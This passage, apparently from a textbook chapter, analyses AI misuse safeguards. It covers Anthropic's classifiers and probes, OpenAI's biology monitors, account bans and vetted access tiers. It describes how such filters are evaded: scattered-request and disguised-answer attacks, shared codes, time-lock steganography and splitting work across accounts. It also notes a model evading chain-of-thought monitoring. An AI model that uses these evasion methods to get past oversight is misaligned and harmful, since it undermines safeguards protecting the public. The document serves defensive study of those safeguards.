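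The grader was a version of Claude with ordinary safety training, so it refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and about 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had run again. Most affected participants resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the answers of two people who had been stopped at the last level.

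Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week so that everyone faced the same system. In a real service, it could have watched for accounts that repeatedly set off the filters and retrained the filters on whatever those users discovered, much as Peng and colleagues proposed with rapid response. This might have stopped the winners before they finished, or it might have come too late, since one person who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for people with no skill to use.

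Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes more attacks that got past the classifiers in further testing. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others disguise the answer so that it makes sense only alongside the question. The company's next system therefore judges the question and answer together.

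## Constitutional Classifiers++: judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned its filters after finding attacks that beat the first generation. The researchers tested four systems: a new version of the original pair of filters, two intermediate designs and a final one that needs very little compute. All four cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

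### Attacks that separate the question from the answer

In what Anthropic calls a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters the pieces of a request through a long, innocent-looking prompt, and the model puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer. For example, a user might persuade an assistant that must not reveal the endings of detective novels to call each suspect by the name of a flower. The assistant can then write that the tulip was in the library at midnight, and a filter that checks only the answer has no basis for blocking it.

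Such disguises also make the model less accurate. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with and without two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with the first attack and 49 per cent with the second. Guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent, so the first attack removed about 85 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

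Either attack would serve a novice badly if they couldn't check the answers. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy even less. Neither attack used a disguise that can be understood only by reading the prompt, so the test doesn't measure how much such disguises reduce accuracy.

### An exchange classifier

The researchers first replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt before the model answers. As the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. The service stores and reuses the classifier's computations on earlier text, so it doesn't reprocess the prompt for every batch.

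This should help against both kinds of attack. The classifier's input includes the part of the conversation where the user explains what the tulip stands for. When a model reassembles a scattered request, its answer often starts to resemble the ciphers that the researchers had already trained the input filter to block.

The exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers took the input filter, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, and ran it on the answers as well. They dropped the separate output filter to keep the design simple, although a service could use both. The new design needed 50 per cent more compute than the old one because the old output filter was a smaller model.

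### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of it is wasteful. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only the doubtful ones to a more accurate classifier. If the two stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and the first escalates a share $e$ of exchanges to the second, the average cost is

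$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic to it. Setting $c_2$ to 1 gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of the cascade's total, so the best way to save more was to find a first stage that used less compute.

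Many false alarms from the lightweight first classifier are acceptable because the second stage clears most of them before the user notices. OpenAI's two-stage monitor, covered in the next case, works similarly but starts by checking the topic.

A cascade also has a weakness that the original pair of filters did not. Either of the original filters could block an exchange by itself, but the second stage of a cascade runs only if the first escalates the exchange. If the first stage escalates 99 per cent of attacks and the second blocks 95 per cent of those, the cascade stops about 94 per cent. Even a perfect second stage could not raise that above 99 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests, but an attacker can look for new ones that the first classifier misses.

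### A probe as the first stage

The final system uses a probe as its first stage. For each token, the probe adds up the guarded model's activations, giving each a weight fixed in training:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ lists the activations at token $t$ from every layer of the model, $W$ contains the weights, and $b$ is a constant. The result, called a logit, can be any number. The function $\sigma$, which also appeared in the reward model's loss, converts it to a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and higher logits give higher probabilities.

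The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Scores for single tokens are erratic, so the researchers averaged them over the latest $M$ tokens, with $M$ set to 16:

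$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If 15 tokens score −4 and one odd token scores 12, the average is −3, well below zero. The live system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

Training the probe raised another problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two answers that open with the same paragraph about the history of chemistry, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50 per cent throughout that paragraph, although the paragraph itself is harmless. The researchers therefore weighted each token's error by how harmful the probe rated the text at that point:

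$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

As in the 2025 output filter, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the error measure and $y$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The constant $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how unevenly the weights are spread.

Suppose an exchange has only two scores, −3 for the opening and 2 for the rest, which gives weights of 0.007 and 0.993. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.15, because the low score for the opening hardly counts. With equal weights, the loss would be 1.59, mostly because of the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 2.1, because the false alarm gets nearly all the weight. A single false alarm therefore produces a large loss, as it did in the training of the 2025 output filter.

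The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier paid attacks, none by people whose attacks they had used for training. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. The best probe let about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeed, nearly matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

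### Combining the two scores

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too. The system then combines their logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system escalates an exchange when the probe's score is above 0 and blocks it when the final score is above 1 (both thresholds are invented). A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The probe scores the exchange 1 and the classifier scores it −3, so the final score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, and the answer goes through. For a disguised request, the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −0.5. The final score is about 1.4, so the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have rated harmless.

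Suppose the probe gives another attack a score of −1, and the classifier would have given it 4. The combined score would be 1.25, enough to block it. But the probe doesn't escalate the exchange, so the classifier never runs and the attack succeeds.

The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, even though the two learned from similar data, which suggests that they make different mistakes. On the saved attacks, the two together did substantially better than either alone. The researchers chose the best weighting using the same attacks they reported results on. This normally makes a method look better than it is, but it probably made little difference here because equal weights did almost as well.

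Google DeepMind found a similar benefit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a probe that consulted the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash only when uncertain made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Long prompts were especially difficult, so the researchers designed a new kind of probe to handle them. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses against cyberattack misuse.

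### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system, much as in the 2025 contest. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions, and the top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. An attack method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

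| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

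Some of the cascade's saving in computing came from newer models and better engineering, since its second-stage classifier alone needed only a third of the computing that the exchange classifier did. The probe then cut the first stage's computing to almost nothing and escalated only 5.5 per cent of traffic. This reduces $C$ in the compute formula from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report. According to Anthropic, the final system uses roughly 1 per cent of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 filters on the model they guarded.

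Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic claims an 87 per cent drop, from the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 to 0.05 per cent. But the table gives a rate of only 0.073 per cent for the older design, about a fifth of the 2025 figure.

The two figures come from different filters and were measured differently. The 2025 filters covered only chemical weapons, and their thresholds allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on WildChat's longer conversations and refusals of up to 5 per cent of its single questions. For the new comparison, the researchers trained filters of the same design on a wider range of weapons and set the thresholds to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat. Sharma's figure is the increase in refusals in a sample of conversations, whereas the 0.073 per cent is the share of real traffic that the filters refused in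 their first week of use.

Within the table, refusals drop by about 32 per cent, from 730 per million requests to 500. The final system's rate of 500 is also higher than the cascade's 360. The final system's figure comes from a month-long trial in December 2025, in which it ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have blocked. Some of those requests may have deserved blocking, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.05 per cent.

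An average false-positive rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among scientists, as the 2025 results for chemistry questions suggested. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, but still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

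### Whether the final system is harder to break

The vulnerability rate fell by a factor of 3.7 between the oldest system and the newest, but the newest system's rate rests on a single discovery. If the final system were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts should have produced about

$$\frac{13}{695{,}000} \times 198{,}000 \approx 3.7$$

vulnerabilities. If attempts succeed independently and rarely, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding one or none is

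$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

So a system with no improvement would look this good about 12 per cent of the time. The old rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 13 discoveries, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 15 per cent.

Real attempts aren't independent either. One participant may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and the result may depend heavily on whether a few very skilled people take part in a round. Both make a lucky result more likely than the calculation implies.

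The case for judging answers in context is stronger. All three newer systems do this, and they had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4 or 5 per cent of the time. But there is almost no evidence that the final system is harder to break than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none nearly half the time. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it needs little computation.

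Conditions also changed between rounds. The separate filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the two intermediate systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. A newer model may refuse more attacks by itself, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, offered larger rewards and gave participants sample questions with the grading rubrics. These changes probably helped the attackers, so those two systems may be better than their rates suggest.

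The times participants reported do not give a clearer comparison. They spent 30 hours by their own account on the one attack that beat the final system, which the researchers describe as the longest minimum of the four systems. With only one discovery, that minimum is also the average, and it is lower than the cascade's average of 33 hours. The exchange classifier's only universal jailbreak took 100 hours.

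Nobody in the paid programme got the final system to answer all eight questions, even with half the detail. No single method in the programme got the cascade to answer all eight in full detail either, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper reports no such attack on the final system. The programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final system is therefore only weak evidence that skilled attackers couldn't find one.

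### What filters cannot guarantee

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter of this kind can ever be complete, because encoding a harmful text doesn't make it harmless to someone who can decode it. Suppose a user and a model have agreed that "the roses need watering" means "the butler did it". An output filter without the code can't distinguish this message from an ordinary sentence about gardening.

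The proof generalises this by assuming that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes. Any permitted text could then be a forbidden text in code. A filter that checks only the output, without access to the code, can't rule this out, so it would have to block everything to guarantee blocking every forbidden message.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof, which covers only filters that check the output alone, does not apply to filters that check prompts and outputs together. They did not consider methods that use a model's internals. The user normally has to explain the code to the model, and an exchange classifier also receives that explanation. It can therefore block conversations that set up a code, as the 2025 input filter did, even if it can't decode the answer.

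Their other argument still applies to exchange classifiers. A user who knows how to combine several harmless answers can request each one in a separate conversation. In the extreme case, a user could extract a forbidden text one bit at a time from a model with only two permitted answers. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 conversations. A filter that judges each conversation separately can't detect this, but someone looking at the account's activity easily could. Splitting a request this way is less useful to novices, who often don't know which pieces they need or how to combine them.

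Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different limit, which arises because filters usually have less computing power than the models they guard. This gap is hard to avoid because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and its developer would have to make sure the filter was safe too.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter picks two secret prime numbers, multiplies them to get $n$, and asks for

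$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

the remainder when $r$, squared $t$ times in succession, is divided by $n$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do all $t$ squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The setter can use the primes to shrink the exponent. For example, take the primes 3 and 11, so that $n$ is 33, with $r = 2$ and $t = 5$. Squaring five times and keeping the remainders gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The setter knows that the exponent, $2^5 = 32$, can be reduced by $(3-1)\times(11-1) = 20$, leaving $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, whose remainder is also 4. The saving is trivial here but enormous when $t$ is in the billions.

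An attacker can encrypt a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. Language models use random numbers to help choose words, so the attacker can hide the encrypted text by having a model write a prompt with that text in place of the random numbers. Because the encrypted text also looks random, the prompt reads like any other. A model built to recover the encrypted text, solve the puzzle and decrypt the request can then carry it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

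The theorem assumes that such puzzles are slow to solve, which most cryptographers accept. It proves only that *some* models can't be protected this way. Nobody has shown that ordinary chat models decode hidden messages like this, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them.

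They also consider a model that shares a secret key with the attacker, which resembles a planted backdoor. In that case, no filter fast enough to be practical can recognise the harmful prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model.

These limits still partly apply to exchange classifiers, because another of the theorems covers filters that receive both the prompt and the answer. But that theorem assumes harm that no efficient filter could recognise from the text, such as a business plan whose damage becomes apparent only when someone carries it out. Instructions for making a weapon are different, because a person has to be able to understand and follow them.

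A central assumption of these proofs is that the filter has no access to the model's internals, but probes do have access. If a model spends a long time decoding a hidden request, the decoded request has to exist somewhere in its activations before the model can act on it. The probe can use the decoded request without repeating the decoding, so it no longer matters that the probe has much less computing power than the model.

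This doesn't guarantee that the probe will recognise the request. A linear probe only calculates a weighted sum, which may miss the form in which the model represents the request. Anthropic claims that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. That is plausible, but the saved attacks in the probe's test came from people trying to beat other filters. Only the 198,000 attempts on the final system tested a probe against people who could adapt to it. A probe that judges one conversation at a time is also no better than any other filter at detecting a harmful project spread over many conversations.

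### Later tests by outsiders

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. They built 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 known techniques, 1,000 by combining techniques at random and 500 with expert guidance. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas covering weapons and cyberattacks.

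In July 2026, none of the random or expert combinations was a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert ones were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. The researchers estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

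The results for Claude are encouraging, but they apply to the whole product, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from classifiers and how much from safety training. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an automated, adaptive attack that found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded against its classifiers without access to their internals. AISI does not specify which generation of the classifiers it attacked, so the result may not apply to the final system.

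A narrower jailbreak can also have serious consequences. In June 2026, one prompted US export controls on Anthropic's models. Willison noted that Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and that the company still claimed nobody had found a universal one for Claude Mythos. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier said to block the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, a figure that covers only this one known attack.

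AISI's attack took about 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as participants sent to Anthropic's final system during the whole paid programme. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, but an ordinary account would probably have been closed after repeated flags. AISI therefore recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges as well as checking each one separately.

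## Monitoring in deployment: two-stage checks, review and account bans

The company that hosts a model knows which account sent each request, so it can act on an account's history of flags as well as on a single exchange. It can pass flagged conversations to a reviewer, restrict the account or close it.

OpenAI described a system of this kind to guard against biological weapons in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, an assistant that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but added the safeguards as a precaution. By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had extended the design to cyberattacks.

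### A topic check, then a content check

OpenAI sorts biology requests into three groups. Weaponisation covers help with almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers practical help that could advance either a vaccine or a weapon. Low-risk dual use covers general explanation that wouldn't enable anyone to do laboratory work. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests in the first group and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with dual-use topics.

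Two automated checks back up this training. A fast classifier checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, decides which group the answer belongs to and whether the user may see it. For example, if someone asks why bread dough rises, the classifier flags the topic as biology and the monitor lets the answer through as general science. The checks run on all of the agent's traffic and cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

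This is a cascade like Anthropic's, except that the first stage checks for a topic rather than for danger. Some disguises, such as posing as a vaccine researcher, therefore don't work against it, because the request is still about biology. A code that replaces every biological term with the name of a flower might still get past the first stage.

OpenAI reported these results for ChatGPT agent. Recall is another name for the detection rate.

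| Check | What it has to separate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from everything else | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these figures, and the two rows come from different tests. The topic classifier's test set resembled ordinary traffic and had automatically generated labels. OpenAI had set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of biology content. The monitor's test set consisted of hard cases labelled by biologists, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor's recall on ordinary harmful requests is therefore probably higher than 83.8 per cent, although an attacker who adapts to the monitor could push it lower.

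If the two checks erred independently, they would catch about 80 per cent of dangerous content (0.96 × 0.838). The model's own training is an earlier layer of defence. ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9 per cent of difficult prompts written by experts, leaving 12.1 per cent for the checks. If the checks missed a fifth of those, about 2.4 per cent of the prompts would succeed, or one in 42. This estimate is rough and probably optimistic, since the layers' failures are likely to be correlated. But even a success rate of one in 42 would give little protection against someone who can try as often as they like.

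OpenAI has since added probes. For Astra, either a probe or an updated version of the older topic classifier can send a text to the monitor, so an attacker has to get past both. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. On a newer set of hard cases, OpenAI found that the monitor performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5.

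### What the user sees when a check fires

The simplest response is to withhold the answer. With ChatGPT agent, users could still sometimes glimpse forbidden information in a summary of the model's reasoning or the record of the agent's steps before the system blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought these fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

In higher-risk uses of Astra, the system can instead pause an answer if a probe on the model's activations suggests that harmful content is coming. The text on the user's screen stops while a separate check examines it, and the answer then either continues or ends there. A false alarm from the probe causes the user only a short wait.

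A service can also pass a doubtful request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. People with innocent questions still get an answer, and the weaker model is less able to help anyone with harmful intent. The service should tell the user about the switch, since otherwise they may assume that the weaker model's flawed answers are the best the service can give. Alternatively, the service can keep the same model but switch it to the stricter refusal setting described earlier.

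### What outside testers found

OpenAI gave 16 experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety an early version of ChatGPT agent and asked them to get past its safeguards. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. For each of those 16, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

FAR.AI, the organisation that later compared four companies' safeguards, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some of the layers but not all. FAR.AI considered the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the agent's safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so little else might stop an attack if that monitoring failed.

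The UK AI Security Institute was more successful, finding seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Its testers could read the monitor's chain of thought and the text of OpenAI's policies, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI fixed all seven before release, but since the testers found that many, there may well have been others they missed.

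For Astra, four private companies looked for jailbreaks, using a testing interface that showed them which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which are based on both how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it reduces the model's performance. This is encouraging compared with the 2025 results, although the testers, methods and criteria were different, and the accounts of all these tests come from OpenAI's own system cards.

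SecureBio's results for Astra appeared earlier. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a newer model, the flagship that OpenAI released in November 2026. In one test, SecureBio asked for help with evading biosecurity screening. Every version with full safeguards refused these requests. But when OpenAI switched off the biology classifiers for the test, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

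Defence in depth worked as intended here, since the classifiers compensated for a model that had almost stopped refusing one kind of request. The case also shows why it is useful to test each layer separately. Testing only the finished product would have revealed no problem, and OpenAI would have released a model with one layer of protection while believing it had two.

FAR.AI's warning about relying on the model's reasoning may also become more important. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Those tests concern a model hiding its own misbehaviour, not a user's, but a monitor that judges requests by reading the chain of thought depends on the same text.

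### From flagged requests to closed accounts

OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to keep asking for help over weeks or months. NTI's *Risky Business*, an article on the agent's biological risks, notes that this makes it feasible to detect such a person and intervene. So OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to make the whole project slow and difficult.

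A simple model shows how much bans can add. Suppose a service detects a share $d$ of harmful requests, blocks those, and closes an account at its $r$-th flag. If each request has the same independent chance of detection, the average number of harmful answers an account obtains before it closes is

$$\frac{r(1-d)}{d}$$

If the detection rate is 80 per cent and accounts are banned at the third flag (an invented rule), an attacker gets an average of 0.75 harmful answers per account. Getting 50 answers would take about 67 accounts. Without bans, it would take about 250 requests from a single account.

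But if the service detects the attacker's jailbreak only 5 per cent of the time, the formula gives 57 answers per account, and one account is enough. Bans greatly strengthen a filter that already works fairly well, but they do little against a jailbreak that the filter rarely detects. This is one reason OpenAI made universal jailbreaks the focus of its work on ChatGPT agent. It pays selected researchers to find them, monitors social media for published ones and has a team that fixes those it finds.

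Reviewing an account's history can also reveal a project in which no single request would set off a filter. OpenAI's planning for cyberattacks includes users who combine permitted steps across several sessions, products and accounts. An account that passes a risk threshold gets a more thorough automated review, and sometimes a person reads the conversations. The reviewers look for signs of malicious intent or a steady progression towards something harmful. For example, a student might ask about a toxin's history, its stability or ways to produce more of it, but it is worrying when a user asks about all three in that order.

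OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely, blocking more of its requests, inviting the user to apply for vetted access, removing the most advanced biology or cybersecurity features, or closing the account. In extreme cases, it may notify the police.

There is little public evidence about how well this works. While testing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran two days of its expert testers' traffic through the enforcement process. Every active tester was sent for human review, and the reviewers banned them all. But the testers were sending one harmful request after another, which is the easiest pattern to recognise. The exercise doesn't show whether reviewers would notice someone who asked one mild question a day, or how many innocent users would also have been sent for review. OpenAI's description of account enforcement for Astra includes no figures for bans, mistaken bans or the time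 it takes to act.

The evidence that users can't assemble a harmful project from harmless pieces is also thin. OpenAI considered this risk low because of an experiment in which people without a background in biosafety took hour-long quizzes about producing two biological agents. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7 to 50.5 per cent on one quiz and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 per cent on the other. The experiment was designed to detect only a large effect, and it fairly convincingly ruled one out. But an hour with the agent is a poor substitute for the weeks or months that OpenAI expects an attacker to need.

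### A campaign that Anthropic found too late for some victims

Developers also publish threat reports describing misuse they have found on their services. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into small technical tasks that each looked innocent, and they told the model it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company.

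Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. By the time it had finished, the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets. The bans stopped the group from using those accounts, but they couldn't recover stolen data or erase what the attackers had learned.

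The case shows that monitoring can uncover an attack that capable people have split into parts, and roughly how slow monitoring can be. It is weak evidence of how often monitoring succeeds, because a company can report only the misuse it has found. Outsiders also can't check the company's report, since only the company has the logs.

A ban also does not keep a determined person away for long. OpenAI tries to stop banned users from returning, and lists multiple accounts and account takeovers among the weaknesses it plans for. It has not published how often it catches either. Someone who can buy or steal accounts can replace those that are banned, and replacing 67 accounts may not be a large expense for a state. They can also split their questions among several companies' models, so that no single company sees enough of them to recognise the project. An attacker who runs an open-weight model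 on their own computer avoids account monitoring altogether.

### Different limits for different users

A vaccine researcher and an impostor can send the same request, and no filter could distinguish them by the text alone. But a company can check who the user is and where they work. Developers increasingly offer a capable model to the public with strict safeguards and to vetted users with looser ones.

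OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and received no extra training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. The two differ only in the limits on their answers and in who may use them. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of a set of questions about biological risks and answered 78.3 per cent correctly, while Astra refused 29.2 per cent and answered 63.3 per cent correctly. Much of the apparent difference in knowledge therefore came from Astra refusing more questions.

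To use GPT-Rosalind-6, an organisation must show that it has a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and control over who can access it. OpenAI still blocks requests for help with making biological weapons. The organisation must also have a qualified person review the model's results before they influence experiments, publications or important decisions.

Anthropic takes a similar approach. It announced in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards.

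OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers, and then to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, when asked to write a working demonstration of a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate for simulated attacks to test an organisation's defences rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. It fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a separate set of advanced requests that went beyond the programme's purpose, so vetted users do not get an unrestricted model.

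Another tier, Daybreak Red, is for authorised work such as breaking into a client's systems to test them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers in November 2026. OpenAI used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. This supports the use of access tiers, because if nobody could use such a model, the flaws would have remained for someone else to find.

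The main danger is that a vetted account becomes more valuable to steal. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue have to turn on additional account security. OpenAI also accepts that the safety of such programmes depends partly on the customers' own controls, which it can vet but doesn't run. Vetting also puts honest independent researchers at a disadvantage, because a university or drug company can document its purpose and security far more easily than they can.

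### Blocked researchers, reviewers' time and privacy

OpenAI set ChatGPT agent's checks to catch as much as possible, and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless work. In the monitor's test on hard cases, more than a third of the flags were wrong. The expert testers, who were looking for dangerous answers, also reported 25 cases in which the agent was needlessly cautious.

For Astra, the trade-off shows up in the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests without the monitor, Astra safely handled 99.8 per cent of severe biology requests, up from 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 97 per cent of dual-use requests, up from 91.1 per cent. It also wrongly refused 2.2 per cent of harmless biology requests, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.1 per cent. The results of SecureBio's test of the whole system, described earlier, moved in the same direction.

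Mistakes accumulate when a company judges accounts instead of single requests. A biologist who asks 1,000 questions in a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false flag, will get about ten false flags on average. Under the three-flag rule in the example above, the service would almost certainly close the account. A workable rule has to depend on how serious the flags are and what share of the user's requests they make up, and a person has to review the doubtful cases. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It expanded its vetted programmes partly for this reason.

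Human review takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and its monitor flags one in 1,000. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, the reviews take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight hours each. Judging whether a question about a virus is suspicious also requires someone who knows virology, and OpenAI uses biological-threat experts for some of this work. Reviewing only accounts with several flags reduces the workload considerably, but it gives a careful attacker more time before anyone looks.

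Monitoring also reduces privacy. A company can link a request to one from last month only if it kept last month's conversation, and someone has to read an account's conversations to review it. If the company deletes logs after 30 days, reviewers can never see more than a third of a three-month project. Keeping logs longer helps with detection, but it also means that more private conversations could leak, most of them from people who have done nothing wrong. Monitoring is becoming more widespread. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings.

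Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI doesn't retain their data. OpenAI upholds these agreements while running a separate monitor for misbehaviour by Astra itself, so it can't always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation. Some requests from other companies' software arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check each of these requests, but it can't connect them or automatically pause the conversation they belong to.

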